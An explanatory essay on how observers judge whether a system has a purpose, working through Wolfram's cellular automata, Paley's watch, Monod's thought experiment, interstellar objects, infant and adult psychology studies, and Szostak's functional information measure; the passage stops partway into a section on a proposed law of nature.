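# How to Tell Whether a System Has a Purpose or Function

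## The question and its terms

A purpose is what a thing is for. People find purposes in tools, buildings, rituals and the organs of animals. Philosophers call an explanation *teleological* (from the Greek *telos*, an end) when it accounts for something by what it is for. Such explanations are common in biology but rare in physics. Biologists explain bones by the support they give the body, but nobody explains a rock by saying that it exists in order to fall (Zerella 2025, *Teleological Explanations*). Telling which things have purposes is a separate problem. The physicist Stephen Wolfram posed it in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) using a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a fixed rule updates step after step. He asked how someone who came across one, with nobody there to explain it, could tell whether anyone had created it for a purpose.

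Wolfram raised the question while discussing how people might recognize extraterrestrial intelligence, but it is also hard to answer for things humans made. At Stonehenge, he notes, it is at best unclear which features the builders meant to serve a purpose. Being told the purpose may not help much, because on his account people accept a purpose only when they can follow a chain of consequences from the thing to a purpose they already understand.

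Wolfram holds that nobody can tell for sure that a system was made for a purpose by "just looking at the system", though people can often guess. Read strictly, this is a modest claim, since looking at something establishes very little about it for sure. The important questions are how good the guesses can get and what information besides the system's appearance would improve them.

### A cellular automaton, worked by hand

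The simplest cellular automata consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. Write 1 for black and 0 for white. At every step all the cells take new colors at once, and the new color of a cell depends only on its own present color and the colors of its two immediate neighbors. Three cells with two possible colors each make eight combinations, so a complete rule is a list of eight answers. Here is the list for rule 30:

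| Left neighbor, cell, right neighbor | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New color of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 30 gets its name from the bottom row, 00011110, which is 30 in binary. Each of the eight answers can be 0 or 1, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which Wolfram numbers from 0 to 255 in this way in *More Cellular Automata*. Rowland summarizes rule 30 in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2006): if a cell and its right neighbor are both white, the cell takes the color of its left neighbor, and otherwise it takes the opposite of that color.

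Now start with one black cell in an endless row of white ones. The black cell has white on both sides (010), so it stays black. The white cell to its left has a black cell on its right (001) and turns black. The white cell to its right has a black cell on its left (100) and turns black too. Everywhere else the combination is 000 and nothing changes. The second row is therefore 111. For the third row the combinations, from left to right, are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the table gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. One more round of the same work produces the fourth row:

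```
      1
    1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The pattern widens by one cell on each side at every step. Its left edge settles into stripes, while much of the rest looks random. The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Wolfram found 50,098 black cells among its first 100,000 and no repetition in the first million steps, though when he wrote the book he knew of no proof that the column never repeats. In 2019, according to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, he offered $10,000 for a solution to each of three problems about this column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether the two colors appear equally often in the long run, and how much computation it takes to find a given cell.

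An observer can know the entire mechanism of rule 30, which fits on an index card, and still lack answers to basic questions about its behavior. Knowing the mechanism also doesn't help with the separate question of whether rule 30 has a purpose.

Nobody designed Rule 30. Wolfram found it by running all 256 rules of its kind to see what they did. He says most of the cellular automata in his book came from this sort of survey of the simplest possible rules. He built a few others for particular tasks. People later found uses for Rule 30. Mathematica used it to generate random integers until version 6.0, and an architect put its pattern on the wall panels of Cambridge North railway station.

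The same eight answers have been a list entry, a software component and a decoration. Someone who examines only the grid of cells sees the same thing in each case. This is probably the simplest argument that inspection cannot settle the matter. Two things can look identical but have different purposes, because the purpose depends on what people did with them. The argument does not show how often such pairs occur. If they are rare, a guess from appearance could still be right most of the time.

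### Purpose, function, goal and by-product

*Purpose*, the broadest of these words, covers whatever a thing is for. The purpose of an umbrella, for example, is to keep off the rain.

A *function* is the effect that a thing or a part is for, as distinct from its other effects. The function of a heart is to pump blood. The throbbing sound it also makes is a *by-product*, an effect or feature that comes along with something else and is not itself for anything. Usefulness alone doesn't make a by-product a function. Doctors learn a great deal by listening to a heart through a stethoscope, but hearts don't make the sound for that purpose. The stock example among philosophers is that noses hold up glasses, although that is not what noses are for.

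A *goal* is an outcome that a system itself steers toward. A warm-blooded animal, for example, shivers when it is cold and sweats or pants when it is hot, which brings its temperature back to about the same value. An umbrella has a purpose but no goal, because it does not steer toward any outcome. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues proposed in 1943 that goal-directed behavior, in both animals and machines, is this kind of correction by negative feedback, in which a departure from some state triggers a change that reduces the departure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) traces several later accounts of living systems back to that proposal. A system's goals can also differ from the purpose it serves for someone else. A householder may keep a guard dog to deter burglars, while the dog's own goal may be to get fed.

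Unlike a mere effect, a function is something a thing can fail to perform. Something is wrong with a heart that cannot pump enough blood to keep its owner alive, but not with a nose too flat to hold glasses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers commonly expect a theory of function to allow for malfunction, distinguish functions from accidental benefits, and show how naming a function explains anything. Not everyone accepts these requirements, and theories differ on what a function explains. On one view, it explains why a part is there. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windshield wipers, whose capacity to clear water explains why the manufacturer put them on the car. The rival approach focuses on what a part contributes to the working of the whole.

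Three more words describe features of objects. A feature is *functional*, in a narrower sense than the one above, when it does practical work, like the edge of a knife. It is *ornamental* when it is there for its looks, like a pattern engraved on the handle. It is *ceremonial* when it is there for its part in a rite or formal occasion, like the ribbon on a wedding cake knife.

Ornament and ceremony are purposes in the broad sense (Wolfram writes of "ornamental or ceremonial functions"), so finding that a feature has no practical use does not show that it is a by-product.

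### Truth, evidence and convenience

Much confusion about purpose comes from failing to distinguish three questions: what makes it true that a thing has a purpose, what evidence shows that it has one, and whether describing it as having one is merely convenient.

The claim that wipers are for clearing rain is true because of facts about the people who designed the car and what they were trying to achieve. Hearts had no such designer, so if it is true that hearts are for pumping, some other fact has to make it true. Many philosophers of biology point to natural selection, on the grounds that hearts exist today because the hearts of ancestral animals pumped blood. Others point to how a beating heart keeps the whole animal alive, including the heart itself.

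We can have good evidence for a claim about function without knowing what makes the claim true. The physician William Harvey wrote in 1616 that the chief function of the heart is to pump blood through the arteries, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. If the selection account is correct, Harvey identified the function without knowing about the selection that made his claim true. Conversely, the people who put up a stone circle presumably had reasons, so there is a truth about what the circle was for, but the evidence may no longer exist. In his note *Purpose in archeology*, Wolfram observes that many large prehistoric structures line up with geographical or astronomical features, and that it is almost never clear whether anyone intended the alignment.

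Convenience is another reason to describe a system in terms of purpose. Wolfram points out that people often do this when it seems simpler than describing the system's mechanism, even for physical systems that settle into a state of minimum energy. For example, a ball in a bowl ends up at the lowest point, so it is convenient to describe the ball as seeking that point. A broader example is the principle of least action, which Wolfram, in *Teleology*, dates to the mid-1700s. A physicist can find the path of a thrown ball by comparing all the paths between its start and finish and picking the one with the smallest value of a quantity called the action (strictly, one whose action is stationary under small changes of path). The calculation runs as if the ball were aiming at its landing place, but it gives the same path as the step-by-step laws of motion, which involve no aim.

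Rule 30 can also be described in both ways, either as a system that achieves the purpose of carrying out a sophisticated computation or just by its table of eight answers. The convenience of describing something in terms of purpose doesn't prove that anyone had that purpose in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether such a description could still be true in some sense that doesn't involve a maker. Some treat talk of purpose in biology mainly as a description of how living things behave, while most want it to explain something as well.

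The original claim, that looking at a system can never settle whether someone created it for a purpose, concerns only one source of evidence. It leaves open what a notebook, a witness or a fossil record could add. The phrase "created for a purpose" also assumes an answer to the question about truth, because it presupposes a creator. This works for umbrellas but not for hearts, so any general way of telling whether a thing has a purpose must also cover things that nobody made.

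### A short history of the problem

Aristotle recognized four kinds of answer to the question why something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates the first three with a statue's bronze, its shape, and the artisan who cast it, and the fourth, the *final cause*, with the health for the sake of which someone goes walking. In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle considered the objection that teeth might come up sharp in front and broad behind by necessity, just as rain falls by necessity and not in order to make corn grow, and that animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the others perished. He replied that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, that chance results are never so regular, and that whatever is not by chance must be for an end. The last step is weak, because a blind physical law also produces regular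 results. In the 1600s Francis Bacon, Thomas Hobbes and René Descartes rejected final causes in the study of nature, Bacon because he thought them unproductive and Descartes because he thought it presumptuous to guess at God's intentions. *Final Causes and the Clockwork Universe* (McLaughlin 2023) recounts how the next generation brought them back. Robert Boyle and Isaac Newton both looked for signs of God's intentions in nature, and Christian Wolff later coined the word "teleology" for such inquiries. McLaughlin still finds some truth in the older view that the period abandoned final causes, because its favorite model of the universe was a clockwork, which, unlike a mill, does no useful work that could count as its goal. In David Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* (1779), a speaker grants that we can infer a builder from a house, because experience has shown that houses come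 from builders, but denies that the universe is enough like a house to support the same inference. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass without appeal to intention, yet he also denied that anyone could judge objectively that an intention lay behind it. Darwin then explained how living things could become well adapted without a designer, and people have argued ever since about whether he removed purpose from biology or gave it a new basis.

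Hume's point about the house also applies to the automaton. People recognize houses as the work of builders because they have long experience of houses and builders, but hardly anyone has such experience of cellular automata. The proposed tests try to make up for this lack of experience in different ways. Some use only the thing itself and a candidate purpose. They check whether the thing looks purposeful, whether it achieves the purpose without much excess, and whether the purpose gives a simpler description than the mechanism does. Others need outside information about the thing's history of selection, its role in a larger system, the behavior of comparable systems made at random, or the intentions and customs of the people who made and used it.

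## Judging purpose from appearance

The most familiar way to tell whether something has a purpose is to look at it. This can be treated as a detection procedure. An observer looks for regularity or coherence in a thing's shape or movement and judges from that whether it was made for something. The observer can raise a false alarm, by seeing purpose in a thing that has none, or miss a purpose that is there.

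### Paley's watch

The English clergyman William Paley gives the best-known defense of judging this way in *Natural Theology* (1802). He imagines finding a stone on a heath, and then a watch. For all he knows, the stone has always been there. He rejects that explanation for the watch because its spring, chain and wheels work together to move a pointer at a steady rate, and they would not do so if they were shaped or arranged differently. He concludes that the watch had a maker who meant it to tell the time.

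Paley thinks the conclusion holds even if we have never seen anyone make a watch, if the watch runs badly, or if some parts seem to do nothing. He proposes testing those parts by experiment. If the watch stops or slows when a part is lost, the part is useful even though nobody can say how. If nothing changes, the part may be superfluous, but the other parts are still evidence for the conclusion.

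Paley admits that the observer has to examine the watch and perhaps needs "some previous knowledge of the subject". That knowledge matters because rule 30 also depends on the exact arrangement of its parts. Starting from one black cell, it has used all eight entries in its table by the fifth row, so changing any one of them changes the pattern, but hardly anyone would infer a maker from that. The watch also has a result that the observer already cares about, the time of day. Someone from a society without hours could take the watch apart, find that every wheel affects the pointer's motion, and still not know why anyone would want a pointer to move that way.

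Paley then applies the same reasoning to the eye. An eye needs a more strongly curved surface to focus light coming from water than light coming from air, and the lens of a fish's eye is much rounder than that of a land animal. He was right that the eye is for seeing, but he also inferred a maker from the fit between structure and task, and Darwin's theory undercut that inference. Appearance can therefore be good evidence that something has a function even when it is poor evidence that someone designed it.

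### Monod's machine

Jacques Monod, a French molecular biologist, opens *Chance and Necessity* (1970) with a thought experiment about whether a machine could tell artifacts from natural objects on a planet such as Mars. He imagines testing the machine on Earth first. The reading notes *Chance and Necessity by Jacques Monod* (2026) follow the thought experiment page by page.

He gives it two criteria, which biblio-excerptise's *Chance and Necessity* summarizes. The first is regularity: artifacts tend to have flat surfaces, straight edges, right angles and exact symmetries, while natural objects almost never do. The second is repetition. A maker who wants the same thing again produces near-copies, so artifacts of one kind closely resemble each other. Monod considered repetition the more decisive of the two. The test on Earth goes badly:

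| Object | Machine's verdict | Did anyone make it? | Is it for anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| River pebble | Natural | No | No |
| Quartz crystal | Artifact | No | No |
| Wild bees' hive | Artifact | Bees did, automatically | Yes |
| Bee | Artifact | No | Its organs have functions |

The machine was wrong to flag the crystal, whichever kind of object we wanted it to detect. Whether it was also wrong about the hive and the bee depends on the kind. It was wrong about both if we wanted objects that somebody planned, but it did rather well if we wanted objects that are for something or have parts that are. Monod was asking about artifacts, so he had to keep improving the machine.

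In the biblio-excerptise notes, Amitabha Mukerjee raises another difficulty with repetition. How similar two things look depends on who is comparing them. Red-vented bulbuls all look alike to people, but presumably not to other bulbuls. Lentils also resemble one another about as closely as charcoal briquettes do. Whoever builds the machine must decide which differences count, and that brings back some of the human judgment the machine was supposed to replace.

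Monod next has the machine analyze what objects do as well as their shape. This still doesn't separate artifacts from living things. Horses and cars are both built to cover ground. An eye and a camera both form images, using a lens, a diaphragm and a light-sensitive surface.

Monod then adds how each object came to have its shape. A maker shapes an artifact from outside by applying forces and materials to it, while an animal grows through interactions inside its own body. Now the machine can tell a bee from a car, but it groups crystals with animals because crystals also take their shape from internal forces. Finally, he adds where the information in the structure comes from. A living thing gets it from a parent with the same structure. Crystals can reproduce a structure too, but Monod separates them from organisms because they are much less complex and have no apparatus that works toward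 an end.

The later versions do better because they use an object's history as well as its appearance. The machine has to observe the object forming or trace its parent.

### Coherent movement: rule 110 and Langton's ant

Patterns that unfold over time can give an even stronger impression of purpose than still shapes. Rule 110 is a cellular automaton like rule 30, and their tables differ in only three of the eight outputs (those for the neighborhoods 110, 101 and 100). Yet Wolfram says rule 110 has a "local coherence" that reminds people of engineering or purposeful human activity. People can see that a lot is going on in rule 30, but they tend to assume that none of it is coherent enough to achieve anything.

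The difference comes from what an observer can follow. A typical run of rule 110 has a regular background of 14-cell blocks that repeat every 7 steps, and Wolfram describes the structures that appear in it as disruptions of this background. Some stay in place, others move, and their collisions can have complicated results. An observer can track one structure across the grid and watch it affect another, much as one might watch the parts of a machine or messages passing along a wire. Rule 30 has little of this kind to track. Its localized structures always seem to move at the same speed, so Wolfram presumes that they cannot interact in this way.

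He explains the impression by saying that rule 110 does its computations in a way that looks "at least somewhat similar" to the way humans do theirs. If he is right, the impression is evidence of a resemblance to human methods, but very little evidence of anyone's intentions. Nobody wrote either rule to do a job, although the one that looks aimless was later used in Mathematica.

Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Chris Langton invented in 1986, is harder to watch without thinking of a purpose. The "ant" is a marker on a grid of white and black squares. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's color and moves forward one square. On an all-white grid, it first makes small patterns, many of them symmetrical, and then a growing mess for most of its first 10,000 steps. After that, it repeats a cycle of 104 steps forever, extending a diagonal strip.

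To many viewers, Langton's ant seems to have been trying to build a road all along. Serendip's *Exploring Emergence*, an educational website, points out that the ant has only four instructions (how to turn and what color to leave, for each color of square) and that none involves a road. Its writers, who had not asked Langton, guess that he was trying out simple instructions and was as surprised by the road as anyone else. The guess is reasonable because there are only sixteen instruction sets of this form, so a curious person could find the road by trying them all.

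The ant also reaches the same result from different starting points, which people associate with real goals. Every finite starting pattern tested so far eventually leads to the road, although nobody has proved that all of them must. But unlike a shivering animal, which is correcting a drop in its temperature, the ant has nothing that registers whether a road exists. It wanders until it falls into a cycle, and on clean white squares that cycle repeats forever.

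### False alarms in astronomy

Astronomers have had to make judgments like these about real objects, usually from little more than a signal or a moving point of light. Wolfram recounts that in the early 1900s, people took complex radio signals for messages from extraterrestrials because they assumed that only technology could produce radio signals. The signals came from effects in the Earth's magnetosphere, the region around the planet where its magnetic field dominates.

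A more famous case began in 1967, when the PhD student Jocelyn Bell detected a radio pulse that repeated every 1.33 seconds. *Little Green Men* (Koberlein, 2013) describes how she and her advisor, Antony Hewish, found that the source stayed fixed relative to the stars, which ruled out an origin on Earth. They labeled it LGM-1, half jokingly, for "Little Green Men". Bell soon found a similar source in another part of the sky, and two civilizations signaling in the same way seemed much less likely than a natural cause common to both. The sources were pulsars, rapidly rotating neutron stars whose pulses are regular because a heavy spinning body turns at a very steady rate without anyone intending it to.

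The visitor 'Oumuamua, which a telescope in Hawaii discovered in October 2017, was the first known object to enter the solar system from interstellar space. It accelerated slightly more than gravity could explain, yet it showed no visible cloud of gas that might have pushed it. Shmuel Bialy and Abraham Loeb suggested in 2018 that it could be a solar sail, a thin sheet that sunlight pushes along. Ćirković (2022), in *Alien technology, conjunction and ergodicity*, sympathizes with searches for alien technology but finds a mistake in how people think about this case. Write A for "'Oumuamua is an artifact" and S for "it is a solar sail". By the rules of probability,

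P(A and S) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both are true is also a case in which A is true. People often judge the more detailed story to be the more probable one, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Ćirković put the question to about a dozen astrobiologists in an informal email poll, and he reports that they did even worse than the subjects of the classic psychology experiment on this fallacy. So small a poll proves little. But the sail does show where an impression of design can come from. Loeb has acknowledged the influence of his association with the Breakthrough Initiatives, a program that promotes solar sails for interstellar travel.

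In 2023, Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that the push on 'Oumuamua came from a natural process, hydrogen escaping from its ice. Most astronomers think 'Oumuamua is natural, but they had only about two months to observe it and can't observe it again to check.

Astronomers had far more data on the third known interstellar object, 3I/ATLAS, which the ATLAS survey discovered on July 1, 2025. Within weeks, Adam Hibberd, Adam Crowl and Loeb asked in a paper whether it might be alien technology, partly because its orbit lay close to the plane of the planets and passed fairly near several of them. Loeb acknowledged that it was most likely a comet. The James Webb Space Telescope then found a cloud of gas rich in carbon dioxide around it. On November 19, 2025, NASA officials said the object was a comet, while Loeb continued to list features he considered anomalous. In December, the Breakthrough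 Listen project observed it with the Green Bank radio telescope and found no artificial signal. The orbit was unusual, but people can find something unusual about almost any new object if they examine enough of its features.

### Purposes that do not show

The opposite error, failing to recognize an artifact, is harder to document because people can't record what they didn't notice, but there are good reasons to expect it. Wolfram notes that most serious searches for extraterrestrial intelligence have looked for radio signals at sharply defined frequencies, which human transmitters have tended to produce. But such regularity limits how much information a signal can carry, so it is less useful in more advanced technology.

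A small calculation shows why. Suppose a message consists of 1,000 symbols, each independently an A with probability 0.9 or a B with probability 0.1. Anyone can see that the message is mostly A's. The average information per symbol, in bits (binary digits), is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

so a good code can send many such messages using about 470 bits each instead of 1,000. The coded version has almost no visible pattern. If 0 were still much more common than 1, or if one stretch helped to predict the next, the sender could use that regularity to shorten the message further. A fully compressed message therefore looks like noise to anyone without the code.

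Wolfram guesses that ongoing communications between extraterrestrials would look like this. A beacon meant to catch strangers' attention would need some recognizable regularity, though that regularity would not prove that anyone intended it. People often suggest a sequence of prime numbers as a beacon, but Wolfram argues that a vast range of systems can compute one without any apparent need for intelligence.

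The purpose of a physical artifact can also be hard to recognize from its appearance. Engineers have usually built machines from parts whose behavior they can easily predict, which is why so many machines move in simple, repetitive ways. Wolfram expects that more thoroughly optimized technology will behave in more complex ways, even when its purpose is simple. If he is right, a detector trained on clocks and engines would become less accurate as technology improved.

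Even some human products are hard to recognize as purposeful from their appearance. People searching sonar images for wrecks, or aerial photographs for buildings, commonly look for straight edges. This works for ships and houses, but a stone tool may have no straight edges, and Wolfram notes that it can be very difficult to tell such a tool from a naturally broken rock. He also says that without detailed knowledge of the culture and setting, it is almost impossible to know whether a splash of paint is purposeful abstract art or an accident.

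Observers can also mistake a designed object for a natural one. The philosopher Lewis White Beck said in 1971 that, without an intelligible signal, people would always be tempted to explain alien artifacts as natural products because they prefer simple explanations. Ćirković quotes him along with the astronomer Malcolm Longair, who remarked that astronomers can easily reconcile theory with observation as they add parameters to their models. If a natural explanation could have fitted almost any observation, its fit is weak evidence that the object is natural.

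### How people judge

Psychologists have used simple, controllable displays to study what triggers the impression of purpose. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 undergraduates a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid from one another.

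Viewers who thought that a triangle wanted something were wrong, but the film as a whole did have a purpose, because Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements deliberately. The experiment shows that a few moving shapes are enough to make people see goals. It doesn't measure how often people would see goals in shapes that moved at random.

György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues looked for the same tendency in infants in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995). They repeatedly showed one group of one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Another group saw the same jump, but with the barrier off to one side, where it blocked nothing. They then removed the barrier and showed both groups two scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, and in the other it took the straight path, which no infant had yet seen.

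Infants usually look longer at what surprises them. If they had learned only the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path. Instead, infants who had seen the barrier in the way looked longer at the old jump, which now served no purpose. The second group showed no such difference. In *Goal Attribution without Agency Cues* (1999), Csibra and colleagues found a similar result at nine months but not at six. The result did not depend on the circle appearing to move by itself. The infants seem to have expected the circle to reach its destination by an efficient route. Looking times can't show whether they also credited it with a desire.

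A more recent result is a reason for caution about richer interpretations. In a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, infants watched one character help a climber up a hill and another push it down. Afterward, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), repeated the experiment across 37 laboratories with 1,018 infants, of whom 567 met the criteria for the analysis. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. This doesn't refute the barrier experiments, because infants might recognize that the climber is trying to get up the hill without preferring whoever helps it. But it does show that a striking result from a small infant study can shrink greatly in a larger test.

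Adults make related mistakes about nature, particularly when they have to hurry. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies* (2013), Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge whether explanations were true or false. Some explanations wrongly gave natural things a purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. One group had about three seconds for each sentence, and another had no time limit.

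The hurried scientists accepted more of the false purpose explanations. They still did well on the control sentences, so careless reading under pressure is unlikely to account for the whole effect. Scientists accepted fewer false explanations overall than undergraduates or other members of the public, but a second study found no difference between scientists and humanities scholars. Kelemen and her colleagues conclude that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education restrains this tendency without removing it. The results may support only a weaker conclusion, because trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, and a hurried reader may accept the sentence because both facts are true and plainly connected.

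Together, the experiments suggest that people's built-in ability to detect purpose tends to mistakenly find it in things that move coherently or have useful effects, a tendency also seen in how readily people credit chatbots with goals. This ability is little help in judging noise and paint splashes, which offer neither cue.

### How much weight the verdict can bear

How far to trust a judgment based on appearance depends on how common purposeful things are in the place being searched. Imagine a detector much better than Monod's, which flags 95 of every 100 artifacts and only 1 of every 100 natural objects. In a workshop where half the objects are artifacts, about 99% of the flagged objects are artifacts. If the same detector, with the same error rates, is used on a planet where one object in a million is an artifact, fewer than 1 in 10,000 flagged objects are artifacts.

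Judging by appearance probably seems more reliable than it is because most people spend their days among things that other people made, where something with a straight edge nearly always had a maker. Nobody knows what proportion of things on Mars were designed, and for cellular automata the proportion depends on whose collection one examines.

A striking appearance is still a reason to look further. Astronomers examined the gas around 3I/ATLAS, for example, and archaeologists who suspect that a flint is an arrowhead can look for traces of the hundreds of orderly blows it takes to make one, or for microscopic wear from use. An irregular appearance is a weaker reason to drop the question, especially if any makers could have been efficient or had customs unlike our own.

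## Judging purpose from economy of means

An observer with a particular purpose in mind can check how much a system does that the purpose doesn't require, which is more definite than asking whether the system looks designed. Wolfram suggests using this to guess whether somebody set the system up for that purpose. The guess is more plausible if the system does little that is extraneous to the purpose. Under a stricter version of the criterion, the system must be minimal, meaning that nothing simpler of the same kind would achieve the purpose.

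His example of a purpose is making a pattern that expands uniformly. One candidate is rule 254, under which a cell becomes black if it or either of its neighbors is black. Here are its first four rows next to those of rule 30:

```
    Rule 254              Rule 30

      1                     1
    1 1 1                 1 1 1
  1 1 1 1 1             1 1 0 0 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1         1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

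The patterns produced by rule 254 and rule 30 both widen by one cell on each side at every step. Rule 254 does little else, while rule 30 also produces a complicated interior that doesn't affect the widening. So if someone chose one of these rules to produce an expanding pattern, it was probably rule 254.

Rule 222 draws exactly the same triangle as rule 254 when the starting row has a single black cell. Their tables differ only in the entry for a white cell between two black ones, and that combination never comes up from this start. If the starting row has two black cells with a white one between them, rule 254 fills the gap at once and rule 222 leaves it open forever. An observer has to know which starting rows the maker had in mind to say which rule suits the purpose better. Rule 250 makes a triangle that expands just as fast, but its cells alternate between black and white. Whether that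 makes it more economical than rule 254 depends on whether using fewer black cells counts as a saving.

### Doubling the width of a row

Wolfram works through a harder task, in which a cellular automaton has to turn a row of n colored cells into a row of 2n. The colors are numbers, with 0 for a blank cell. The input is n − 1 cells of color 1 followed by one cell of color 2, and the output should be 2n cells of color 1. For n = 3, 112 has to become 111111.

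He begins with a six-color rule that someone might construct using ideas from traditional engineering. A single marker goes back and forth. It moves left until it reaches an uncounted original cell, recolors that cell as a tally mark, travels to the right-hand end, adds a new cell there and returns for the next one. When no uncounted cells remain, a sweep from left to right restores the color and adds the last cell. Each trip is longer than the one before, so the number of steps grows with the square of n. The total is 2n² + n, counting the starting row as the first step.

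A four-color rule does the same job much faster. Its marker passes along the row only once, from right to left. Each cell it passes sends a signal to the right end, where it adds one cell. The signals travel at the same time, so the whole job takes 3n steps.

Someone thinking about the problem might not come up with anything better than that. But a three-color rule has only 27 entries, one for each combination of a cell and its two neighbors, and each entry can take three values. That makes 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987 rules, few enough for a computer to search. Wolfram found 4,277 that work, or about one in 1.8 billion. The fastest is rule 5407067979, which takes 3n − 1 steps. This is what it does for n = 2:

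```
1 2
2 1 1
1 0 1
2 0 2
1 1 1 1
```

Between the first row and the second, the 1 turns into a 2 because it has a blank on its left and a 2 on its right. The old 2 turns into a 1, and so does the blank cell just past it. Anyone with the table can check every change this way, but it is much harder than with the six-color rule to say what each change contributes to the doubling. Wolfram comments that the three-color rules often seem to work in considerably more complex ways than familiar artifacts, and that some look more like natural systems. An observer wouldn't find symmetry either, because no three-color rule that treats left and right alike can do the doubling.

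| Rule | Colors | Steps for n cells | Steps for 10 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-color rule | 6 | 2n² + n | 210 |
| Four-color rule | 4 | 3n | 30 |
| Rule 5407067979 | 3 | 3n − 1 | 29 |
| A slower three-color rule | 3 | 2(n² − n + 1) | 182 |

The last row of the table shows that fewer colors don't guarantee fewer steps. A designer could also minimize other things, such as how many of a rule's 27 entries change the color of a cell. Wolfram counted these and found between 8 and 19 among the working rules. The fastest rule, 5407067979, has 17, far from the minimum. He accepts that different criteria of optimality can lead to different rules. This weakens the test, because an observer who has guessed the purpose must also guess what the maker was trying to minimize.

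It can be hard even to establish that a system achieves the purpose. Rule 1340716537107 doubles every row up to 23 cells wide and fails at 24. An observer who tried only the first twenty widths would have classified it as a doubling rule. That classification might still have been right if its user never needed a row wider than 23 cells.

### Functional information

The count of working rules suggests a way to measure how demanding a purpose is. In 2003, the biologist Jack Szostak proposed a measure of this kind, *functional information*, for molecules such as RNA, a chain built from four kinds of unit. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), he objected that the usual measures of a sequence's information ignore what the molecule does. For example, a chain that binds to a certain target has more functional information when fewer chains of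 the same length can bind to it.

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, write the definition as

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ).

Here x is the task, Eₓ is a level of performance at that task, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform at least that well. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that half as many configurations are good enough. Functional information ranges from zero, when every configuration is good enough, to log₂ N, when only one of N is. There are 4¹⁰ (about a million) RNA chains of ten units, so no such chain can have more than 20 bits for any task.

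We can work out functional information by hand for the 256 two-color rules. For a pattern to widen by one cell on each side at every step, on a background that stays white, a rule must give white for 000 and black for both 001 and 100. The other five entries can be anything, so 2⁵ = 32 rules qualify, and the functional information is −log₂(32/256) = 3 bits. Only rules 254 and 222 draw a solid triangle, so the functional information for that task is 7 bits.

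Wolfram doesn't use this measure for his doubling rules, but his two counts are all that the formula needs:

−log₂(4,277 / 7,625,597,484,987) ≈ 30.7 bits.

This figure applies only to three-color rules. There are 4⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, four-color rules, far too many to search one by one. The figure also counts tables separately even when they use the same method. Wolfram notes that up to 6 of the 27 entries may never be used on the inputs he tried, and a rule with six unused entries has 3⁶ = 729 versions that behave identically on those inputs. The figure also depends on the standard. If the rule must also finish within 3n − 1 steps, fewer rules qualify and the figure rises, to at most 42.8 bits, its value if only one rule qualified.

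For molecules, an experiment can replace a search. Szostak made many RNA chains, isolated those that bound to his target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. According to Quanta Magazine, the functional information of the best binders came ever closer to the theoretical maximum.

None of this shows that a molecule or a rule is *for* the task in question. Wong and colleagues define functional information only relative to a specific function. The same enzyme can score high for one reaction and zero for most others, and somebody has to choose the reaction before calculating the score.

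Rule 30 shows how much the measure depends on the choice of task. For the task of widening steadily, rule 30 belongs to the same 32 rules as rule 254 and gets the same 3 bits, so the measure doesn't reflect its extraneous interior. Suppose the task is instead to draw rule 30's own pattern from one black cell. The pattern depends on all eight entries of the table, so only one rule in 256 can draw it, which makes rule 30 the minimal two-color rule for the task. It gets 8 bits, the maximum, and more than rule 254 gets for its solid triangle. Yet hardly anyone would take this as evidence that somebody made rule 30 to draw that pattern.

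An observer who is free to pick the task after seeing the system can always find one that it performs with great economy. Which tasks strike people as possible purposes also depends partly on what they can describe simply. Economy is stronger evidence of purpose if the observer names the task first. If someone decides to look for doubling and then finds it in the next three-color rule they examine, they have good reason to doubt that the rule was drawn at random, because a random rule had about one chance in 1.8 billion of passing that test. But the rule could still come from either an engineer or a selection process in which nobody intended anything.

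### A proposed law of nature

Functional information became more widely known when some researchers proposed a law about it. The mineralogist Robert Hazen had worked with Szostak on a fuller definition, published in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007). They also simulated small programs that evolved by mutation to carry out computations. The programs' functional information rose over time, sometimes in sudden jumps.

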